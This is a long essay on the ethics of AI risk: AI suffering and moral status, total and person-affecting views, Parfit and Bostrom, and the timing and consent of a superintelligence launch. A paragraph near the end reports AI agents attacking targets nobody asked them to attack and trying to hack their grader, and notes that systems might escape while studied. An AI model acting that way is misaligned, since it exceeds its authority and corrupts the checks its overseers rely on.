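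So most researchers rejected Metzinger's goal of not creating such systems, while the public leaned towards it. The median respondent wanted to be about two-thirds confident that an AI system had experiences before giving it moral consideration, which is a high threshold for anyone who accepts Metzinger's reasoning. Both groups thought it only slightly more likely than not that people would be able to tell whether a system had experiences.

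The definition covers a system that sees colours but feels no pain, so the forecasts are not specifically about suffering, and Dreksler and colleagues note that people may be more sceptical when a question emphasises pleasure and pain. The statement about safeguards did not specify whom they would protect. Many of the 85% may have been thinking of danger to humans, since 59% of the public believed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. The invitation to researchers did not reveal the topic, which makes it less likely that only enthusiasts replied. AI systems have become far more capable since 2024, so the answers might be different now.

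Some philosophers think that harm to AI systems may not require consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss *language agents*, programs that use a language model to observe, remember and plan. In one experiment, 25 such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and worked their answers into its plans. On several leading theories, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about, given one's beliefs. On these theories, the agent wanted the party. If getting what it wants is good for it, as some theories of well-being imply, the agent's life could go better or worse.

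Most suffering-focused thinkers would be unconcerned by this if the agent felt nothing, because an agent that fails to hold its party and feels nothing has not suffered. Shiffrin's account of harm as a gap between a life and a will might cover a frustrated agent more easily, though she was writing about people. It is doubtful that an unconscious system can have a will in her sense, because her idea of enduring a harm seems to involve the experience of enduring it.

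Testing whether a system can suffer may itself cause suffering. Wolfson imagines a researcher who cuts a medical AI system off from all input for six hours to see whether it shows distress. Its requests for data become repetitive and start to resemble pleas. She would need its consent to continue, but a system can give real consent only if it has the kind of mind she is testing for. Stopping whenever the system objects would not be enough, because some refusals don't matter, such as a thermostat's "refusal" to turn on the heating in a warm room.

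Wolfson's solution draws on the Talmud, the body of Jewish law and commentary, which often deals with how to treat beings of uncertain status. Researchers would sort systems into three tiers by their behaviour. Systems with no sign of inner experience would get the same protection as laboratory equipment. Those that showed signs such as distress or stable preferences would get limited protections and a procedure resembling consent, and those that researchers strongly presumed to be conscious would get full moral consideration. Researchers would watch for changes during an experiment and suspend it if new signs appeared.

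This would be easier for an ethics committee to apply than a theory of consciousness, but behaviour is a poor guide to suffering in systems that learn from human writing. A language model may plead because people in its training data plead in similar situations. Another might suffer without complaint because its developers trained it to be cheerful. A committee using the three tiers would protect the first system and could leave the second with no more protection than an ordinary machine.

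## The view that the total expected good decides, with future people included

On the *total view*, happiness counts as much as an equal amount of suffering, whereas people who put suffering first would give up a great deal of happiness to prevent torment. The best outcome on the total view is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, no matter who exists. Suppose each person's whole life gets a score, positive if the life is worth living and negative if it is worse than nothing. A world of three people who score 10, 10 and −5 has a total of 15, so it is better than a world of one person who scores 14. Adding a fourth person who scores 10 would improve the three-person world as much as raising an existing person's score by 10.

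The total view only ranks outcomes. *Utilitarianism*, in its usual form, adds that people ought always to choose the act with the greatest expected total. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) treats these two claims separately. Someone could accept the ranking while believing that rights limit what people may do to reach the best outcome. Those who think the total expected good decides accept both claims.

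### What consent counts for

The sum counts only well-being, so consent has no weight of its own. Utilitarians still have practical reasons to ask for it. People usually know their own interests best, so a refusal is good evidence that an act would make them worse off. When the taxi passenger declines to jump the bridge, the driver learns that the five minutes are not worth the risk to the passenger. Asking is also a useful general rule. If surgeons operated without asking on everyone they expected to benefit, they would sometimes be wrong, and many sick people would avoid hospitals.

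Such a rule could be useful for AI too. Suppose twenty companies can build a dangerous system, and each estimates whether it would do more good than harm. If each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic company decides for everyone, and its estimate is probably too high. Requiring companies to win public agreement first would guard against that mistake.

But a utilitarian who was sure of her estimate would have no further objection to acting without consent. She would let Wealthy drop his gold on the islanders, an act Shiffrin condemned, if it did them enough good. And if all eight billion people alive refused a risk, their refusals would be evidence only about their own interests, which a large enough benefit to later generations could outweigh.

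Consent does not make an outcome good, either. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone freely chooses the long life, nobody's life is cut short, and human history ends when they die. Parfit still thinks this would probably be very much worse than carrying on, given what later generations could achieve. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick went further and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" (quoted in Torres, 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*).

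### Peace, a war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

The best-known case for counting future people comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion, so killing everyone could cut off nearly all of civilisation's possible history.

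With today's population, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million. If 10<sup>16</sup> people could otherwise live in the future, killing the last 80 million would also prevent all those lives, more than a million for every person who died in the smaller war. This assumes that the survivors would recover. If they were going to die out within a century anyway, the two wars would be much closer in how bad they are.

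People can agree with Parfit without being utilitarians. He describes another group who see little value in the mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would also think the larger war far worse, because the greatest achievements probably lie ahead. They might disagree with utilitarians about AI, though, because a world of simple, contented digital minds could have an enormous total of happiness but no art or science.

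### Safety before speed

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* with an apparent case for developing advanced technology as fast as possible, given how much future lives matter on this view. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup>, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10<sup>13</sup> potential lives. The loss is far greater if computers can run human minds. A star might power 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second and a brain needs about 10<sup>17</sup>, so each second of delay would lose roughly 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives.

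Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. If people have a billion years to use, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than one in 100 million.

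This argument supports delaying advanced AI but not giving it up. Existential risks also include a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and if people could never settle other stars without advanced AI, banning it forever might lose nearly as much as extinction would. A pause could also raise the total risk, for example if there were a nuclear war that AI would have helped prevent. So a utilitarian has to know whether a pause would make humanity safer overall, and she can't work that out from the size of the future.

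Bostrom reaches a different answer under a *person-affecting view*, on which an act is better or worse only through its effects on particular people. If only those already alive matter, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, which he considers comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. Speed also becomes important if some people alive now could survive long enough to share in an enormously better future, because anyone who dies of old age first will miss it. He returned to this argument in 2026.

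### How many future lives to count

A one-in-a-million risk of extinction carries an expected loss of 8,000 lives if only people alive today are counted, and 10 billion if 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are included. But 10<sup>16</sup> is a possible number of future lives, not a forecast. Ten billion people would have to be born every century for 100 million years to reach it.

Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people have inflated the value of reducing existential risks. For example, suppose dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% risk of extinction every century. Humanity can then expect to last about 1,000 more centuries, with about 10<sup>13</sup> future people. The expected loss from the one-in-a-million risk from AI is then about 10 million lives instead of 10 billion. If the other dangers carry a 10% risk every century, the expected loss is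 only about 100,000 lives.

Those who prefer the larger figures expect the other dangers to shrink. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mogensen quotes, thinks the present level of risk is too high to last more than a few centuries. He expects people either to destroy themselves or to become much safer, in which case they could have a very long future. This is plausible if the danger comes from a few technologies that people can learn to control, but less so if every century brings new ones. But even the lowest of these estimates is more than ten times the 8,000 lives lost when only the present population counts.

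### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

The numbers become unmanageably large if digital people count. Torres cites an estimate that at least 10<sup>58</sup> of them could live in the future. If crossing a street has even a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of ending humanity, the expected loss from each crossing is 10<sup>28</sup> lives. Staying at home must also have some such chance, so the calculation is no help in choosing between them. An AI company could just as easily claim a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance that finishing its model a day early would save all those lives.

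The same problem arises with smaller numbers. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people from certain death or pay for research that would cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. If there would otherwise be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the research saves 10,000 lives in expectation. On the total view, she should therefore fund the research and let the 1,000 people die, even though the research will almost certainly make no difference to anyone.

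It is tempting to answer that probabilities this small should not count. But Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory about the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features:

- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. Francis, in *Summary*, gives the everyday example of borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark to put on a party, because a lottery ticket might win tomorrow.
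- A *timid* theory permits passing up a gain of any size to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to beat B, and B to beat C, without A beating C.

A series of trades makes the difficulty clearer. The first trade gives up the certainty of saving a million people for a 90% chance of saving a billion. The second gives that up for an 81% chance of saving a trillion, and each later trade likewise cuts the probability by a tenth and multiplies the number of people by a thousand. Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 200 of them the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. Anyone who accepts every trade, and thinks a series of improvements must be an improvement overall, has to prefer that chance to saving a million people for certain. Refusing a trade means explaining why a slightly lower probability matters more than saving a thousand times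 as many people. Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off has the same problem, because a tiny reduction that took a probability below the cut-off would outweigh any gain, however large.

None of this helps an AI company if the danger is as large as some experts think. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction from AI in double-digit percentages. He sees merit in counting future generations but now considers it an impractical detour, because AI might kill people alive today by 2030. A 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths among people alive today. The paradox matters more to a single donor or engineer, whose effect on the risk may be tiny.

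### Double or nothing

The same reasoning that leads utilitarians to avoid a minute risk of extinction can lead them to accept a huge one. Suppose an AI system has a 51% chance of doubling the value of the whole future and a 49% chance of killing everyone. If the future without it is worth 1, building it is worth 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so a utilitarian should build it. She should accept the same gamble whenever it is offered again, however many times humanity has already survived it.

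| Bets accepted | Chance that humanity survives | Value if it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten bets, humanity has about one chance in 840 of having survived, but expected value has gone up by 22%. All of that value lies in the unlikely case where every bet succeeds. A person who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop, and if she never stops, she is practically certain to destroy the world.

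Utilitarians can reply that nobody faces this choice in reality, because one can usually wait. If a century of safety research raised the chance of success from 51% to 52%, the expected value of the first bet would rise from 1.02 to 1.04. The delay would use up about one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. A utilitarian would therefore keep waiting until more research hardly improved the odds. This is a good reply for AI, as long as developers can wait without anyone less careful overtaking them. But it does not explain what would be wrong with taking the bet if waiting were impossible.

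Another reply is that an outcome with twice the total good need not count twice as much in decisions. Mogensen explains that the standard axioms of decision theory, once extended to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, require a *bounded* utility function, which levels off as outcomes get better and never passes some maximum. If a doubled future counted as only 1.9 times as good, the first bet would be worth 0.51 × 1.9, or 0.969. That is less than 1, so a utilitarian would turn the bet down, as she would for any multiple below about 1.96.

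Bounded utility also prevents tiny chances of vast gains from dominating the decision, but it has the odd consequence that the value of an extra happy life depends on how good the universe already is. If distant galaxies are full of happy creatures, the utility function may already be nearly flat, and a utilitarian should be cautious. If they are full of miserable ones, she might have to seek risks instead. Whether to build an AI system on Earth could then depend on the well-being of aliens it will never affect. A function that levels off also makes a vast future less important in Parfit's comparison. If another thousandfold increase in value hardly matters when a bet offers it, it is hard to maintain that losing it in a war would be immensely bad.

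Neither reply gives any weight to the fact that eight billion people have not agreed to the bet. Someone who believes in a right against risk would object to the first bet even if the odds were far better. On the total view, the bet is no worse than if everyone had voted for it, unless the lack of a vote affects somebody's well-being.

### Whether an act can wrong people who do not yet exist

Utilitarians count future well-being without asking whether anyone wrongs future people. Many other philosophers think that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. This view still allows for duties to people who aren't born yet. In an example from *The Further Future*, someone leaves a man-trap on his land, and ten years later it maims a five-year-old child. He is to blame, even though the child did not exist when he left the trap.

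Large social changes affect who is born, which the trap did not. Parents who meet later, or conceive a month later, have a different child. An AI system that changed where people worked and whom they met would soon change who was born, and after a few generations the world would contain almost none of the people who would otherwise have lived.

Suppose companies build AI hastily and, as a result, people in 2200 live poor and closely watched lives that are still worth living. They can't say that the companies made them worse off, because if the companies had waited, other people would have existed instead. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. It matters most for lasting damage like this, which leaves later lives worse but still worth living. It hardly matters for a system that might kill everyone next year, because the victims would be people already alive. It may also matter little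 for a system that creates minds in torment, because those minds would have been better off never existing.

Parfit tests people's intuitions with three cases. Ruth is pregnant and can take a painless treatment, without which her child will die at forty instead of eighty. Refusing it would be worse for her child and clearly wrong. Sarah isn't pregnant, and any child she conceives will die at forty. Most people think it's still permissible for her to have a child, because the child will probably have a good life. Clare can conceive now and have a child who will die at forty, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty.

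Most people think Clare ought to wait. But if she doesn't, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah does nothing wrong. So Parfit concludes that the objection to Clare's choice must involve the other child she could easily have had instead, since it can't be based on anything she does to the child she has.

Parfit defends the *No Difference View*, on which bad effects matter just as much when they are worse for nobody. On a *Two-Tier View*, such effects still matter, but less. David Boonin holds that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody. He admits that this would allow a wealthy society to choose an energy policy that slightly raises its standard of living and poisons tens of thousands of people 500 years later. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some alternative would be worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. That answer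 works better for Clare's case than for the energy policy, because the safe policy would be worse for the present generation. Delaying AI would also be worse for some people, so Boonin could make the same objection there.

In 1984 Parfit found the problem so awkward that he wanted to keep it from the people deciding whether to expand nuclear energy. He thought they would choose better if they falsely believed that a risky policy would be against the interests of the people it later killed.

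The total view deals with Clare easily, since eighty good years add more well-being than forty. But it also treats extra people as a gain. Ten billion people with excellent lives, each scoring 100, have a total well-being of one trillion. Twenty trillion people with lives barely worth living, each scoring 0.1, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. AI could make something like it possible. Mogensen describes a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson in which copies of human minds, each existing for minutes or hours, do most of the work. If every copy's life were slightly good, a utilitarian would have to prefer a large enough number of copies to any given number of flourishing humans.

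### Miserable lives and happy lives

Extinction would prevent future people from existing rather than give them worse lives. Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argue that this cannot harm merely possible people, so those people have no claim that anyone create them. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to both arguments. A utilitarian need not take a side, because she could agree that extinction would wrong no unborn person and still think it far worse than any smaller disaster.

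Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but pain, but they don't think couples have a duty to create happy children. The *procreation asymmetry*, which Jeff McMahan discussed in 1981, is the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson had argued in 1967 that people have no obligation to keep humanity going if everyone freely chooses to have no children. One explanation is that someone suffers if a miserable child is created, but no one misses out if a happy child is never conceived.

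Critics say the asymmetry makes extinction desirable. Some future people are bound to be miserable. If their misery counts against creating them, and everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, it would be best to create nobody. Mogensen answers that this argument assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad, which supporters of the asymmetry have strong reasons to deny. He uses a case with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, and gives each a score for their whole life.

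| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Outcome B only adds a happy life to A, so by the asymmetry it is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same two people have a larger total, shared equally. C is therefore not worse than A, although Afryea has lost a point. Adding Beom-seok was supposed to be neutral, yet it has made up for her loss. John Broome, who rejects the asymmetry for this reason among others, calls such neutrality "greedy". A similar argument with three people shows that a happy life can make up for a miserable one, so supporters of the asymmetry don't have to welcome extinction.

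People who accept the asymmetry may find it just as hard to say that extinction would be worse than survival. In world A, Afryea exists without Beom-seok and scores 5. Suppose instead that she scored 6 and Beom-seok existed with a score of 1. This looks like an improvement for her plus a neutral addition. But a world in which both score 5 would be better than that one, and by the asymmetry it would be no better than A. So the world with scores of 6 and 1 is not better than A, even though Afryea is better off in it. Frick believes humanity is valuable in itself and worth preserving for that reason. But if adding happy people can cancel a benefit to Afryea, it might cancel that value as well.

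### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres organises these disagreements by separating the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Nearly everyone thinks the process would be bad if it caused suffering or early deaths. On an *equivalence view*, nothing else about extinction could be bad. On a *further-loss view*, the absence of humanity is an additional loss. On a *pro-extinctionist view*, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

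If a catastrophe killed more and more people over a week, almost everyone would agree that it got worse with each death. After the last death, it would get no worse on an equivalence view, suddenly get much worse on a further-loss view, and get better on a pro-extinctionist view. Narveson and Torres hold equivalence views, and utilitarians who expect a good future hold a further-loss view. Torres counts Knutsson as a pro-extinctionist because Knutsson has called an empty world the best possible one, although he does not call it good.

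In one of Torres's cases, a superintelligence convinces everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. If its arguments are honest and people choose freely, an equivalence theorist sees nothing bad in this, and most pro-extinctionists would be pleased. A further-loss theorist would consider it an immense tragedy. If the system killed everyone with drones and engineered germs instead, all three groups would be horrified, including Benatar, who accepts only voluntary extinction. Many people who don't mourn the end of humanity therefore still care a great deal about consent, which matters much less to the utilitarians who mourn that end most.

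Equivalence theorists can still worry about AI. Killing eight billion people would be the worst catastrophe possible, and Torres thinks dying out could bring extra misery, because the last survivors could not take comfort in knowing that life would go on for others. But some people who say they oppose extinction might accept our species being replaced. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include a superintelligence that had killed everyone.

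Whether a utilitarian regrets extinction also depends on how good she expects future lives to be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they score 1 on average and a 10% chance that they score −10. The expected score is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, so a painless extinction would be better than survival. Animals count in the sum too. American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and Mogensen reports sharp disagreement about whether such lives are worth living. If these lives are bad enough, and people go on farming this way, the total could be negative even if most humans are happy.

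### How the population views judge three outcomes

Philosophers have changed the total view in several ways to avoid the repugnant conclusion. On the *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its score is above a certain level. If the level is 10, adding someone who scores 8 makes the world worse by 2, even if she is glad to be alive. On the *average view*, the best outcome has the highest average score, so adding people in agony can count as an improvement if everyone else is in greater agony.

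The table leaves out any separate claims about rights or consent, and assumes that the people alive now have lives worth continuing.

| View | Quick, painless extinction | Loss of a good future | A future full of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Very bad if the future would be good, mainly because of the lives it prevents | An enormous loss | Worse than extinction if suffering exceeds happiness |
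| Critical-level view | Bad for cutting present lives short, and worse if future lives would score above the level | A loss only if those lives would score above the level | Worse than extinction, and even mildly happy lives can make it worse still |
| Average view | Bad if it lowers the average | A loss only if those lives would raise the average | Bad if it lowers the average |
| Person-affecting view that counts only people already alive | Bad for the eight billion people who lose the rest of their lives | No loss, except to people alive now who would have enjoyed it | Bad only for people alive now who would live to suffer in it |
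| Procreation asymmetry | Bad because of the deaths, not because of the people it prevents | No loss from the missing happy lives, though other values may be lost | Bad, though enough happy lives might make up for some miserable ones |
| Negative utilitarianism | Better than survival if it reduces total suffering, including that of animals | No loss | Far worse than extinction |

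## The view that not building advanced AI is also a gamble with lives

Delaying superintelligence seems to do little harm on the total view, but much more if we count only people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Some people conclude that refusing to build it also gambles with lives. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case for this. The paper shocked some readers who knew his earlier argument for putting safety before speed.

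### Surgery or Russian roulette

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies." Other critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A roulette player is healthy and will stay healthy if he puts the gun down, but Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a man with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, he can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill him, or it might give him many years of better health.

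He expects superintelligence to cure diseases, reverse ageing, and reduce other dangers such as war and engineered germs. People who forgo it will go on dying of old age and will still face those dangers. It may be sensible to wait until developers can build it more safely, but people could die in the meantime, just as a patient could die while waiting for a more skilful surgeon.

The paper deliberately considers only the interests of people alive now, leaving out future generations, digital minds that might matter morally, and several more exotic subjects. Bostrom says his results do not on their own support any particular policy.

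### When a launch raises life expectancy

World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average living person has 40 years left. He also assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

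Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. A launch then gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 33%. Ex ante contractualists used the same calculation to accept a risk of up to 4.8% for a much smaller gain of two years.

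The 97% depends on everyone getting the treatment. Someone who has a 1% chance of receiving it and would otherwise live 40 more years could expect 53.6 more years after a successful launch, so her limit would be about 25%. A poor farmer could be in that position if the technology's owners charged a high price.

The calculation also allows only two results, sudden death or a long and good life. Several online commenters on the paper pointed out that a badly designed system, or a well-designed one controlled by cruel people, could keep people alive in misery. Suppose there is a 50% chance of 1,400 good years and a 5% chance of 1,400 years each ten times as bad as a good year is good. The good outcome adds 700 expected years and the bad one subtracts the equivalent of 700, so launching would have an expected value of zero. People who give priority to severe suffering would object even if the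 probability of the bad outcome were much smaller.

### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model has an annual death rate of *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and shrinks at a steady rate *r*. If the launch happens after *t* years, a person's expected remaining life is

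*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

The first term is the number of years she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. *E*(*t*) is highest when the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). If the risk is already lower than that, waiting only shortens people's lives on average. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks and rates of progress.

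| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| *Stop waiting when the risk reaches* | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

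Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety improves fairly slowly. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves, unless the danger is enormous.

In the model, if the risk that launching advanced AI kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching at once gives people now alive an expected 700 years of life. The best choice is to wait 8.8 years and launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone, which raises expected life to 774 years. Waiting 50 years would reduce the risk to below 4%, but expected life would drop to about 414 years because 71% of the people now alive would have died before the launch.

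That result depends heavily on the constant death rate. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the 62 million people who actually die each year are only about 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old. The model therefore overstates the number who would die during a short delay by a factor of about three. At today's actual death rate, it would be better to keep waiting until the risk had fallen to about 12%, although that figure would rise as the present population aged.

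An average also hides a conflict between the young and the old. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide. She gives up no safety by waiting another year, so if she cares only about the length of her own life, she should wait as long as the system keeps getting safer and she has not begun to age. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch once the risk from launching falls to about two-thirds. Nearly half the people in the world are younger than 30, so many people might want to go slowly even if everyone were purely selfish.

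### Discounting, better lives and priority to the worse off

One of Bostrom's refinements is a *discount rate*, which makes a year of life count for less the further away it is. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about as much as 33 years without discounting, and one of 40 years for about as much as 18. This lowers the simple model's 97% limit to 44% and, in the example with a 50% starting risk, lengthens the best delay from 8.8 years to about 15. People who discount their own future this way have much less reason to gamble, though it is doubtful that they should care less about it just because it is distant.

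Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer. In the same example, still with a 3% discount rate, the best delay would shrink to about six years if a year of life after the launch were worth twice as much as a year now. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people would still do best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 52%, since they could enjoy that life only if they survived the launch. When the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

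Most people also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He assumes a moderate level of this caution, based on health economics research, and finds that it makes the best delays somewhat longer. In the simple model, it would lower the limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%, because 1,400 years is such a large gain. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the limit would fall from 33% to 26%.

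He then considers giving priority to people who are worse off. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose and more to gain. If a year of life counts for more when these people get it, the best launch date is earlier. Poor people can also expect to die sooner on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

This argument is weaker if a death at 25 is a much greater misfortune than a death at 85. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, about seventy years make a complete life and further years add little. The young then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date is considerably later. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more,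 in which over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health during the rest of it. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would put their grandchildren in danger to extend them.

Medical progress without superintelligence would change the calculation more than any of these refinements. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of us could expect to live that long. He models the rate of safety progress in detail but doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is. Less powerful AI systems might also speed up medical research. If they could provide many of the cures, holding off on superintelligence would no longer mean accepting the present death rate.

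### Going fast and then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until someone builds the advanced system whose safety is in question, researchers have to work with weaker ones. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out.

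A month of delay would therefore improve safety more just after the system became available than it would earlier. In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions, developers should even speed up the early work so that the pause can begin sooner.

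He also models safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. Developers would launch soon if the system kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing, rather than fix a date in advance. The tests he imagines are crude and could rarely distinguish a 10% risk of disaster from a 20% risk. They would be useless if the people in charge had already decided to launch regardless of the results.

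The advice assumes that the danger begins with the launch. But a system capable enough to be worth studying might escape while people were studying it, or its makers might rely on it inside the company long before any public release. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes how a large group of OpenAI's AI agents recently carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident caused little damage, but Amodei fears that more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. If he is right, AI systems may already be dangerous before they are launched.

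Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could also do harm. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to secret or military projects. If computers kept improving in the meantime, AI progress could be explosive when the pause ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful surveillance system, and a temporary ban might become permanent. These are reasons to design a pause carefully. The likelihood of each outcome depends on politics, and Bostrom doesn't estimate it.

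### Who decides about the operation

The heart patient can refuse his operation, even if the surgeon calculates that it would lengthen his life on average, but nobody could individually opt out of the launch of advanced AI. Surgery also endangers only the patient, whereas a launch would be more like operating on everybody in a city at once, including the healthy, with a real chance that nobody woke up.

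Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and thinks this suggests an elitist attitude. If developers asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects that she would not name 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. Häggström considers it paternalistic to answer that she is confused about her own interests, and he doesn't accept such paternalism when the chance of a longer life comes with a very high probability that everyone dies. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes that risk.

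Bostrom replied to a similar criticism in the online discussion of his paper. He said that the patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still work out the benefits and drawbacks to inform it. People can likewise study the effects of launching at different dates without settling who has the right to choose. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is far from ideal, so it is useful to know which way to try to influence it.

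This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation. It leaves the surgery analogy with a smaller role, since risky surgery is acceptable largely because the patient agrees to it. The analogy can show that someone might rationally accept a launch, but forcing one on others requires a further argument.

### Children and the survival of humanity

People want more than long lives for themselves. An old woman might turn down a gamble that was good for her because it was bad for her grandson. Bostrom thinks such concerns largely cancel out, since young people also want their parents and grandparents to live. That may be right for love between people who already exist, but it doesn't cover someone who wants her family, her country or the human race to continue after everyone now alive is dead.

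Suppose that people in 1700 had found a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. If they could otherwise expect to live 30 more years each, drinking it would have raised their remaining life expectancy to 70 years. There would also have been a 95% chance that nobody born since would have existed. Many people would think it monstrous to drink the potion, and would say the same of a generation that took a similar gamble today. But someone who cares only about the people alive when the choice is made has to say that they should have drunk it.

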